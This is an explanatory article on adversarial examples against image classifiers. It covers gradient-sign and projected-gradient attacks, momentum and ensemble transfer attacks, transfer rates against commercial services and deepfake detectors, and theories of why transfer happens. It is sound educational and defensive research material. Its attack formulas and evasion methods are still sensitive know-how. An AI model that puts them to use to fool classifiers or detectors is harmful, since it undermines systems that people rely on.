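# Adversarial examples in image classifiers, their transfer between models, and what they suggest about shared failures in reinforcement learning

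## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and name what is in it. An attacker changes the pixels slightly, often by less than a person can see, and a classifier that had named the object correctly now names something else. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a robin. VGG-19, a widely used classifier, labels the original photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but mislabels it after each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

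Many adversarial examples also transfer, which means that an image made to fool one classifier fools another that was trained separately. An attacker can therefore fool a system without seeing inside it. When an image fools a model it wasn't made for, the failure probably comes from something the two models have in common. Researchers have since studied transfer in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act by trial and error.

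Spammers were fooling learned filters before this work on image classifiers began. By 2004 they were getting past simple spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, puts both this trick and adversarial examples in the broad category of "evasion attacks", which are attacks on a model after it has been trained.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

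A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel (three in colour), usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. It turns this list into a probability for each class and picks the class with the highest probability. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, or weights, written θ, and training is the search for good values of θ.

That search needs a loss, J(θ, x, y), which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) writes as −log p(y | x). A probability of 0.98 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.02, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker keeps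 the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to raise the loss.

An attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, to decide how to change each pixel. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by slightly increasing the values with positive entries and decreasing those with negative entries. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

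Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect by optimising images and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took a correctly classified image and looked for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used a version of L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, that keeps each variable within set limits. They used it to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the chosen label.

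The search succeeded on every network and every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, an influential network of the time, labelled all the altered images "ostrich", though they looked almost unchanged to a person. The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacked networks got none of the altered digits right at a distortion of about 0.06 (the root-mean-square change per pixel). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet about half the answers were still correct. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with other designs or other training data, which suggests that the right direction is not just an accident of a single training run.

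### The perturbation budget and the gradient sign step

Later work mostly turned the problem round. Instead of asking for the smallest change that works, the attacker fixes a limit on the change and does as much damage as possible within it. That limit is the perturbation budget, ε. Under the maximum norm, the measure most common in this literature, a perturbation η is allowed if no single entry exceeds ε in size:

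‖η‖∞ = maxᵢ |ηᵢ| ≤ ε

Every pixel may change by up to ε, however much the others change. The Euclidean norm instead limits the overall length of η, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels. Both limits are meant to approximate what a person would not notice, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) warns that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. Values of ε also depend on the pixel scale. An ε of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. An ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale is common for black-and-white digits, which stay legible, but it would heavily distort a photograph.

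Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the best perturbation within this budget on the assumption that the loss behaves like a straight-line function near the image. Each pixel then contributes independently, so the attacker should move every one of them by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

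The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. The formula is called the fast gradient sign method, and it requires one gradient computation per image. It is exact for a linear two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label y* by taking a step that lowers the loss for that label, η = −ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y*)). The distinction matters most when a model has many similar classes. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand categories, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the model had rated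 least likely, which produces errors such as calling a dog an aeroplane.

### A linear example with numbers

A model simple enough to check by hand shows why tiny changes can add up and carry over to a second model. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 by 100 grey image. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the image "cat" if the score is above zero. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let each pixel change by at most ε = 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

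To lower the score, the attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.

If the attacker instead chose each sign by tossing a coin, each pixel would still contribute 0.0001 in size, but about half of the contributions would be positive and half negative, so they would nearly cancel. The sum of n such independent terms typically has the size of one term times √n, which here is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The aligned perturbation therefore produces a shift 100 times as large as a random one, although both change every pixel by the same amount. This ratio is √n, so it grows with the image and would be 200 at 40,000 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of the aligned shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the shift can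 grow without limit as n increases with ε fixed.

Now suppose a second linear model has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first model's on 60% of the pixels. The attacker knows nothing about this model and reuses the perturbation made for the first. The perturbation lowers the second model's score by 0.6 across the 6,000 pixels where the signs match and raises it by 0.4 across the other 4,000, for a net fall of 0.2.

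That is a fifth of the effect on the first model, but still twenty times the typical effect of random signs. The two models have little in common geometrically, since their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an angle of about 78 degrees between them. But an angle only a little under 90 degrees is enough for the perturbation to push both scores the same way, and small effects add up across 10,000 dimensions.

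Whether the second model misclassifies the perturbed image depends on how far above zero its original score was. An image with a score of 0.15 on the second model flips to "not cat", while one with a score of 0.6 is still classified as a cat. Suppose that every cat picture scores below 1 on the first model, and that scores on the second are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The perturbation then makes the first model misclassify all the pictures and the second misclassify 20% of them. Random noise of the same size would flip about 0.4%. The perturbation transfers to only some of the pictures because the models agree only in part. Raising ε would increase transfer. At ε = 0.05, the second model's score would fall by 1.

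### Repeating the step

A deep network is nonlinear, so a gradient measured at the original image becomes inaccurate as the image changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* examines piecewise linear networks, which consist of many linear regions joined at boundaries. The paper found more boundaries along the gradient sign direction than along a random one. This is evidence against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples. It is also a practical reason to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

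The repeated version does this, with a step size α smaller than ε:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. Under the maximum norm, this is clipping. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. If the recomputed gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves down to 0.52, a correction the one-step method cannot make. A second clip keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range.

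Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. The single-step method halved accuracy at the smallest limit they tried, which let each pixel value change by at most 2 on the 255 scale. Raising the limit to about 32 barely reduced accuracy further, and beyond that the method worked largely by making the images unrecognizable to people too. The repeated method fooled the classifier more often and with finer changes, up to a limit of about 48.

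In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this method, under the name projected gradient descent, the standard test of a classifier's resistance. They also started it from random points within the perturbation budget. When they ran it from 100,000 such points for each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that one run usually does about as well as a gradient-based search can. A more damaging perturbation could still exist, though. An attack may fail only because it was too weak, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a reliable estimate can require a limit of thousands of steps.

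### Source model, target model and transfer rate

All of these methods need the gradient, and so they need the model's weights. An attack made with access to the weights is called a white-box attack, and one made without it is called a black-box attack. Some black-box attackers can send the system images and use its answers to search for an error by trial. In the strictest case, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, the attacker sends no queries while making the adversarial examples.

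Transfer makes the strict case possible. The attacker computes a perturbation on a source model (many papers say "surrogate"), whose weights they have, and then tries the perturbed image on the target model. The *target model* is the model being attacked, while a *targeted attack* is one that seeks a particular wrong label, so an untargeted attack also has a target model.

The transfer rate is the share of inputs defeating the source model that also defeat the target model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) uses this definition and adds a stricter one for targeted attacks, where the target model must give the wrong label the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on factors including the two models and the data.

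Some of that variation comes from how transfers are counted. Suppose 900 altered images fool the source model and the target model gets 300 of them wrong, for a transfer rate of 33%. If the target model had already misclassified 60 of those 300 before they were altered, the attack caused only 240 errors among the 840 images that the target originally classified correctly, or 29%. The gap would be wider with a weaker target model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, avoided this problem by using only images that all five of their models classified correctly. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

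The general safeguard is to compare the transfer rate with a base rate of failure, which is how often the target model fails on comparable inputs that were not chosen to fool any model. Clean images give one such rate. Images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation give a stricter one, because they show how often the model fails under a disturbance that wasn't designed to fool it. A transfer rate of 20% is strong evidence of transfer if the base rate is 0.4%, but weak evidence if the base rate is 18%.

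How the source model was made also affects what transfer shows. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes an attacker who queries the target model and trains a substitute on its outputs. Transfer improves as the substitute copies the target more closely. High transfer from a substitute is therefore weak evidence that two independently trained models share faults, because the attacker trained the substitute to resemble the target.

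### From classifiers to policies

In reinforcement learning, the trained system is an agent that acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected in it. An environment configuration is one setting of the things that can vary in the task, such as the layout of a maze or the position of the objects in it.

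There are two common ways to attack a policy:

- **Change what it sees.** The attacker perturbs the observations and leaves the world itself alone. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the gradient sign step to policies for Atari games. A game screen has no correct label, so they treated the action that the policy itself rated highest as the correct one and pushed the policy away from it.
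- **Choose the environment.** The observations are accurate, but the attacker picks a configuration in which the policy does badly. This is an adversarial environment.

An attack on a reinforcement learning policy usually succeeds by degree, according to how much it reduces the policy's return, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. A single bad action may have no effect on the return or may lose the whole game. As with classifiers, the source is the policy against which the attacker finds the perturbation or configuration, and the target is the policy on which the attacker then tries it. Transfer is zero-shot when the attacker tries it on the target without any adaptation.

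Adversarial examples may transfer less between policies than between classifiers. Two classifiers can learn from the same fixed set of pictures, but a policy gathers its own experience as it trains, and its early choices affect what it encounters later. Huang and colleagues point out that two policies for the same task could therefore end up relying on quite different features of the screen, even if they started out differing only in their random initial weights.

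## How often do images made to fool one classifier fool another?

Published transfer rates between image classifiers range from 0% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from which attack experimenters use and how they count successes. If any wrong answer counts, the best current attacks can fool most ordinary classifiers by changing each pixel by at most a few percent of the brightness range. Images that barely fool the model they were made on seldom transfer. A second model is also much less likely to give the specific wrong label the attacker chose than to make a mistake of any kind.

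### Handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements on MNIST. They trained six classifiers: three linear models, two networks with two hidden layers, and one classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For each classifier, they looked for the smallest distortions that would reduce its accuracy on the training digits to zero, then showed the distorted digits to the other five.

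The two networks with hidden layers differed only in width. The narrower network misclassified 20.3% of the digits made for the wider one, and the wider network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the narrower one. These rates are low, but the perturbations almost certainly caused the errors, because both networks had labelled every training digit correctly before the attack, and random noise with a larger average change caused 0% errors in both.

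One of the linear models, which had a heavy penalty on large weights, misclassified digits made for four of the other classifiers at a similar rate, between 21.1% and 24.8%. But this is hardly evidence of transfer, because the model also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether transfer depends on shared training images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network of the same design on each, and altered test digits to fool each network. Only 5.9% of the altered digits transferred in one direction and 8.2% in the other, while random noise of similar size caused errors on a little over 2%.

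They then lengthened each perturbation without changing its direction, raising the typical change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The transfer rates rose to 43% and 27%, while the error rate under noise stayed below 3%. The original search had stopped as soon as a digit fooled its source model, which often left it just short of fooling the other. The first, lower rates therefore understated how much the two networks had in common.

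Papernot and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples also transfer between models that learn in different ways. They compared neural networks with four other techniques:

- logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities
- support vector machines, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples
- decision trees, which sort an image by a series of simple tests on its pixels
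- nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training images

They first trained five models with each technique, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits. Using the gradient sign step with ε = 0.3, they found transfer rates above 94% between any two logistic regression models and at least 49% between any two neural networks. The neural network figure is much higher than the 5.9% and 8.2% that Szegedy and colleagues found with separate training sets. One likely reason is that a change of 0.3 in every pixel is about five times the typical change in the earlier test.

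Papernot and colleagues then trained one model with each technique on all 50,000 training digits and tested it on digits altered to fool the other models, mostly with ε = 0.25. Of the digits made to fool the logistic regression model, the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and the decision tree 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the digits depending on which model they were made to fool. A majority vote of all five models gave limited protection, still misclassifying up to 44.14% of the altered digits. The results for different source models are not fully comparable, because the attack on the decision tree made much smaller changes than the others.

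Papernot and colleagues also attacked two commercial services, making a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered inputs and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Each attack used a substitute model trained on the service's answers to 800 queries, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such inputs transfer between independently trained models.

### ImageNet photographs and chosen labels

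MNIST has ten classes and small grey images, so it was unclear whether the same would hold for large classifiers of photographs. Liu and colleagues tested five classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet: ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly.

Liu and colleagues' main untargeted attack changed pixel values by a root-mean-square average of about 23 on the 255 scale. Between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs also fooled a second model, depending on the pair of models. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 14% to 33% of photographs. When they used a gentler search, the average change fell to between 1.2 and 1.6. Every altered photograph still fooled the model it was made to fool, but at most 16% fooled any other model, and for one pair none did.

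These rates come from 100 photographs, so each percentage point is one photograph. A rate of 61% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between pairs of models could easily be due to chance. The difference between the rates for the two perturbation sizes is far too large for that.

For the targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong label for each photograph that was far in meaning from the right one. The attack always worked on the source model, but the other models gave the chosen label to only 0% to 4% of the altered photographs. Raising the change to about 31 did not help.

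Models that misclassify the same image sometimes give it the same wrong label. Liu and colleagues compared models in pairs on untargeted images made with VGG-16. When both models in a pair were wrong about an image, their labels matched in 13% to 40% of cases, even though there were 999 possible wrong labels. An attacker can therefore exploit some shared errors, but cannot easily choose which wrong label a second model will give.

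Using several source models at once made targeted transfer much more common. Suppose the attacker has k source models, and pᵢ(y* | x′) is the probability that model i gives the chosen label y* for the altered image x′. Liu and colleagues searched for an image that makes this quantity small:

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y* | x′) )

The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and Liu and colleagues gave every model the same weight. The expression falls as the average probability of the chosen label rises, so minimising it tends to produce changes that work on several models. A change may still fail on one of them, because the average can be high even when one model gives the chosen label a low probability.

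They attacked four of the five models in this way and tested the images on the fifth. The fifth model gave the chosen label for 38% to 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The changes, at about 30, were larger than in the first targeted test. But images made from a single source with changes of that size had reached 5% at most, so the gain came from using more sources. The attacker also had an advantage against the ResNets, because the four sources always included two other ResNets. With untargeted attacks, 94% to 100% of the images fooled the fifth model, with changes of only about 17.

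Liu and colleagues also uploaded altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its models or training data, and they had not used its answers to build their source models. Of the targeted images made with VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the real content, and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For images made with four models, the figures were 76% and 18%. For one picture of a dog sled, altered to be labelled "rose hip", the service returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The percentages are approximate because Clarifai uses its own vocabulary, so Liu and colleagues had to judge each match themselves. The experiment still shows that images can transfer to a commercial service without the attacker querying it first.

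### Rates in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many attacks designed to transfer, but have often tested them under different conditions. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred of these attacks and ran them in a common framework. Their standard test uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, ResNet-50 as the source model and a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255, with ten steps for an untargeted attack.

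The table below gives some of their results. The vision transformer is a network that divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. The last column gives results for a model trained on adversarial examples as a defence.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Errors by ResNet-50 itself | Errors by VGG-16 | Errors by the vision transformer | Errors by the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
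| One gradient sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten plain steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Images made with ten plain steps fool the source model almost every time, but they fool other models less often than images made with a single step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of the source model that other models don't share. An attacker who compared the two methods only on ResNet-50 would therefore choose the one that works less well against VGG-16.

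Momentum partly corrects this. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps a running total g:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Dividing by ‖∇ₓJ‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, puts each new gradient on the same scale. The image then moves in the direction given by the sign of g. Directions that recur over several steps build up in the total, while brief ones tend to fade.

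Many stronger attacks also average gradients over altered copies of the image, such as resized, shifted or masked ones. OPS combines such transformations with random perturbations. It had the highest transfer rates among the attacks that Wang and colleagues classed as gradient-based, transformation-based or based on a different loss.

With the same source model, photographs and budget, the error rate on VGG-16 ranges from 36.5% to 98.8% depending on the attack. A low rate from one attack is weak evidence that two models fail on different inputs, since a better attack may find failures that both models share. Wang and colleagues found that several later attacks transferred less often than an earlier one, and they suspect that unfair comparisons had hidden this.

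The average transfer rate over many source models can still be low. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested 60 classifiers that label a picture of a face as real or manipulated, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. The attacker altered 2,000 manipulated pictures, with ε = 8/255, to make them pass as real.

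The study used AutoAttack, a standard bundle of methods for testing robustness, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Both fooled their own source detector more than 99% of the time on average. Pictures made using one source detector fooled another an average of 7.21% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.52% with the Carlini–Wagner version.

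The study then counted a picture as a success if either attack, using any of the other 59 detectors, fooled the target. The average success rate rose to 96.37%. Some of those detectors were very similar to the target, so a stricter version excluded any that had the target's exact design or had trained on all of its manipulated training images. The average then fell to 64.48%, and the second attack alone reached 62.59%.

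This exclusion still allowed the source and target to share their earlier training. It also left the attacker with 60 or 80 versions of each picture, depending on the target's training set. The study describes such figures as upper bounds on what an attacker could achieve without feedback from the target, because that attacker would not know which version to send. Each detector came from a single training run, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if someone trained the same 60 designs again.

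Transfer may extend to classifiers that learn no visual features of their own. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed description of how strongly edges run in each direction in each small area of an image. They made the perturbations with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

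The gradient sign step with ε = 4/255 reduced the accuracy of four kinds of conventional classifier by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 31.9%. The single step reduced accuracy more than ten steps did in every comparison, consistent with the table above.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hsain and colleagues used one source model and did not repeat the runs. They also appear to have measured accuracy on the classifiers' training images. One classifier scored 74.3% on those images but 33.4% in an earlier check on held-out images. Much of its accuracy may therefore have come from memorising, and any disturbance to the images could have reduced it. They did not test images with random noise added, which would have separated this explanation from adversarial transfer.

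### How the protocol changes the figure

A single experiment can give a wide range of transfer rates. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs, aiming for a particular wrong label each time, and all 1,000 fool the source model. The target model misclassified 200 of the photographs before the attack, and afterwards it misclassifies those 200 and another 160. The attacker then repeats the experiment with four more source models, and finally adds random noise of the same size to the original photographs. The numbers below are invented.

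| What the experimenter counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, on all photographs | 360 of 1,000 | 36% |
| Any error, on photographs the target first got right | 160 of 800 | 20% |
| An error from at least one of the five sources, on the same 800 | 440 of 800 | 55% |
| The attacker's chosen label, on the same 800 | 8 of 800 | 1% |
| An error under random noise, on the same 800 | 40 of 800 | 5% |

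A paper could report any of the first four rows as the success rate of a transfer attack, but the 55% is the rate when the attacker gets five chances with each photograph.

Wang and colleagues count in the first way, so their figures include any errors the target makes on unaltered photographs. This matters most for the adversarially trained model. Its error rate stays at about 40% under the first three attacks in their table, even though those attacks transfer to VGG-16 at very different rates. The likeliest explanation is that the model gets nearly 40% of the unaltered photographs wrong. If so, even OPS, which brings the error rate to 60.9%, adds only about 20 points.

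They also divide by all 1,000 photographs, including those that failed to fool the source model, so a single step can have a higher success rate on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, the model the attacker used to compute it.

The overall averages that Wang and colleagues give include the source model as well as the twelve targets, which hides much of the difference in transfer between methods. With the source model included, a single step averages 30.3% and ten plain steps average 27.7%. Without it, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%.

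An experimenter who knows the base rate can also correct for it. Let p be the target's error rate under attack and b its error rate under random noise of the same size, both measured on images that it first classified correctly. If every image that fails under noise would also fail under attack, the share of the remaining images that the attack defeats is:

(p − b) / (1 − b)

In the invented experiment, this is (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 16%. Liu and colleagues measured both rates for untargeted attacks, so the same correction works for their results. Their range of 61% to 95% becomes roughly 53% to 93%. Most of the transfer remains, so fragility under noise cannot explain it.

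Budgets are also hard to compare directly because researchers measure them differently. The 23 that Liu and colleagues report is a root-mean-square change, while the 16/255 in the 2026 benchmark is the most that any pixel value may change. Under the second limit, the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 16. The recent attacks therefore achieve their high rates with smaller overall perturbations than Liu and colleagues used in 2016.

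A larger distortion usually raises the transfer rate, but it need not help with every image. Liu and colleagues distorted one photograph by steadily increasing amounts along a gradient direction computed on VGG-16. Four separate ranges of distortion fooled ResNet-152, which classified the photograph correctly between them. An experimenter who tests only one size of distortion can therefore miss a failure at a smaller size.

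When an attack can draw on many sources and only one has to succeed, the success rate can be high even if each attempt is weak. If each of 60 altered versions of a picture had an independent 2% chance of fooling the target, at least one would succeed for about 70% of pictures, since 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70. This shows how the 64.48% for deepfake detectors can be consistent with single-source averages of 7.21% and 19.52% for the same detectors. The calculation does not predict the 64.48%, because some pictures are easier to attack than others and real attempts are therefore not independent.

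The single-source rate is the one to use when someone has found a failure in one detector and wants to know whether another shares it. Someone defending a detector against an attacker who can submit many versions of a picture needs the best-of-many rate. The base rate must then allow the same number of attempts, by counting the pictures that fail under at least one of 60 random perturbations, which can be far more than the number that fail under a single perturbation.

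## Why do separately trained classifiers share adversarial examples?

Researchers offer four main explanations for transfer. Separately trained classifiers may learn similar weights, their class boundaries may lie in nearly the same places, they may rely on the same fragile patterns in the data, or they may compress what they have learned in similar ways. More than one explanation could be true, but each requires two models to have something different in common before an adversarial example transfers, so each implies different conditions under which transfer should fail.

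### Similar weights

In the linear example given earlier, a perturbation transferred because the two models' weights agreed in sign on 60% of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer between deep networks for a similar reason. Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so a network may behave much like the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. That classifier should have roughly the same weights whichever sample of the data it learns from, since otherwise it would not work on new images. A perturbation that fools one network resembling this classifier should therefore fool others that resemble it.

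If this is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions, since a perturbation only has to point partly along the target's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the gradient sign direction by varying amounts and found broad, continuous ranges of wrong answers. If adversarial examples occurred only in tiny, isolated pockets, two networks would rarely share one.

The linear account should also explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep "maxout" network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They then tested two shallow classifiers on the digits, softmax regression, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern. When the maxout network and softmax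 regression both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same label 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks did so 54.3% of the time.

The linear model did agree with the deep network more often, as predicted. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is still far above the roughly 11% expected if each model picked among the nine wrong digits at random. One possible reason is that the RBF network is partly linear, which Goodfellow and colleagues infer from its 53.6% agreement with softmax regression. Another is that some digits may look alike, so that almost any classifier would tend to label a damaged 4 as a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report how often the models agreed on ordinary mistakes, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

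"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives stronger evidence that adversarial examples are not quirks of a single network. Its experiment combined twelve maxout networks, trained with different random seeds, into one classifier. The combined classifier misclassified 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of the networks, and 91.1% of those altered to fool all twelve together.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every error that transfers. It also assumes that deep networks are close to linear, but later work found extra region boundaries along the gradient sign direction, which is evidence against that assumption. Even where the hypothesis holds, it doesn't explain which properties of the images lead separately trained models to learn similar weights.

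### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Two models with different weights can make the same mistake if they change their answers at similar points as an image moves in a given direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how often this happens by counting the directions that fool a model and then measuring the distance between two models' class boundaries.

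To count the directions, they looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none could be made by combining the others. Suppose a step straight along the gradient raises the loss by more than an attack needs, and a fraction α of that rise would be enough. If the loss is roughly linear, the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that each achieve this rise is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

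where d is the number of pixels and the brackets mean rounding down. If a fifth of the full effect is enough, then α = 0.2 and there are 25 such directions. Each one gets its effect from its component along the gradient, and k perpendicular directions can share the gradient equally if each has a component of 1/√k along it. Because the loss of a real network is only roughly linear, Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether each direction actually caused an error.

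*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) counted the perpendicular directions that fool two fully connected networks trained on MNIST. It allowed perturbations of Euclidean length 5, a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 per pixel. On average, 44.28 directions per digit fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions, at the same length, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. These mixtures show that the source's errors fill a connected region, so the target's errors can overlap with them without matching them exactly.

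The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The source network had 15.18 directions on average, and only 2.24 of them transferred, though random mixtures of directions still fooled the target network 63% of the time. Transfer can therefore be common even when few individual directions transfer.

To compare decision boundaries, Tramèr and colleagues started at a test input and moved in a fixed direction until each model changed its answer. If two models change their answers at distances d₁ and d₂, the gap between their boundaries in that direction is |d₁ − d₂|. They used three kinds of direction: toward the nearest test input of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and toward a random input that the model placed in another class. They trained a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST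 and, separately, on a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless.

For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. With two neural networks trained on MNIST, the average distance to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the average gap was 0.32. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum would therefore usually cross both boundaries. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues had found earlier, that transfer rose sharply when they lengthened their perturbations without changing the direction. The main exception was the support vector machine. When it was the source model, the gaps in adversarial directions were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues think this came from the way their version combined several two-class models.

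*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses two objections to the idea that adversarial examples transfer because models have similar boundaries. Models with similar boundaries should give the same answers, but models often disagree. Transfer is also often stronger from model A to model B than from B to A, even though similarity is symmetric. The paper replies that only the boundaries near a particular image matter. An altered image transfers exactly when one of the target's boundaries separates it from the original. Transfer can still be stronger in one direction, because attacks on A and on B move the image in different directions.

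A small gap between two models' decision boundaries makes transfer likely, but saying so comes close to restating what transfer means. It does not explain why separately trained models have boundaries so close together.

Another experiment by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that classifiers share adversarial examples because of the data. Without using a source model, they took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and moved each test digit toward the other class along the difference between the two averages. With a shift of length 4, some digits showed a faint trace of the other digit, but a person could still read them easily. The shift reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

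Tramèr and colleagues also proved that such a perturbation must fool a model some of the time if the model's internal features preserve the direction between the two averages well enough. The convolutional network did not meet this condition and was the hardest to fool.

### Fragile patterns in the data

People can easily see and understand the difference between two average digits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that image collections also contain many patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct label. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using these patterns. A small perturbation that reverses one of them can fool every classifier that relies on it.

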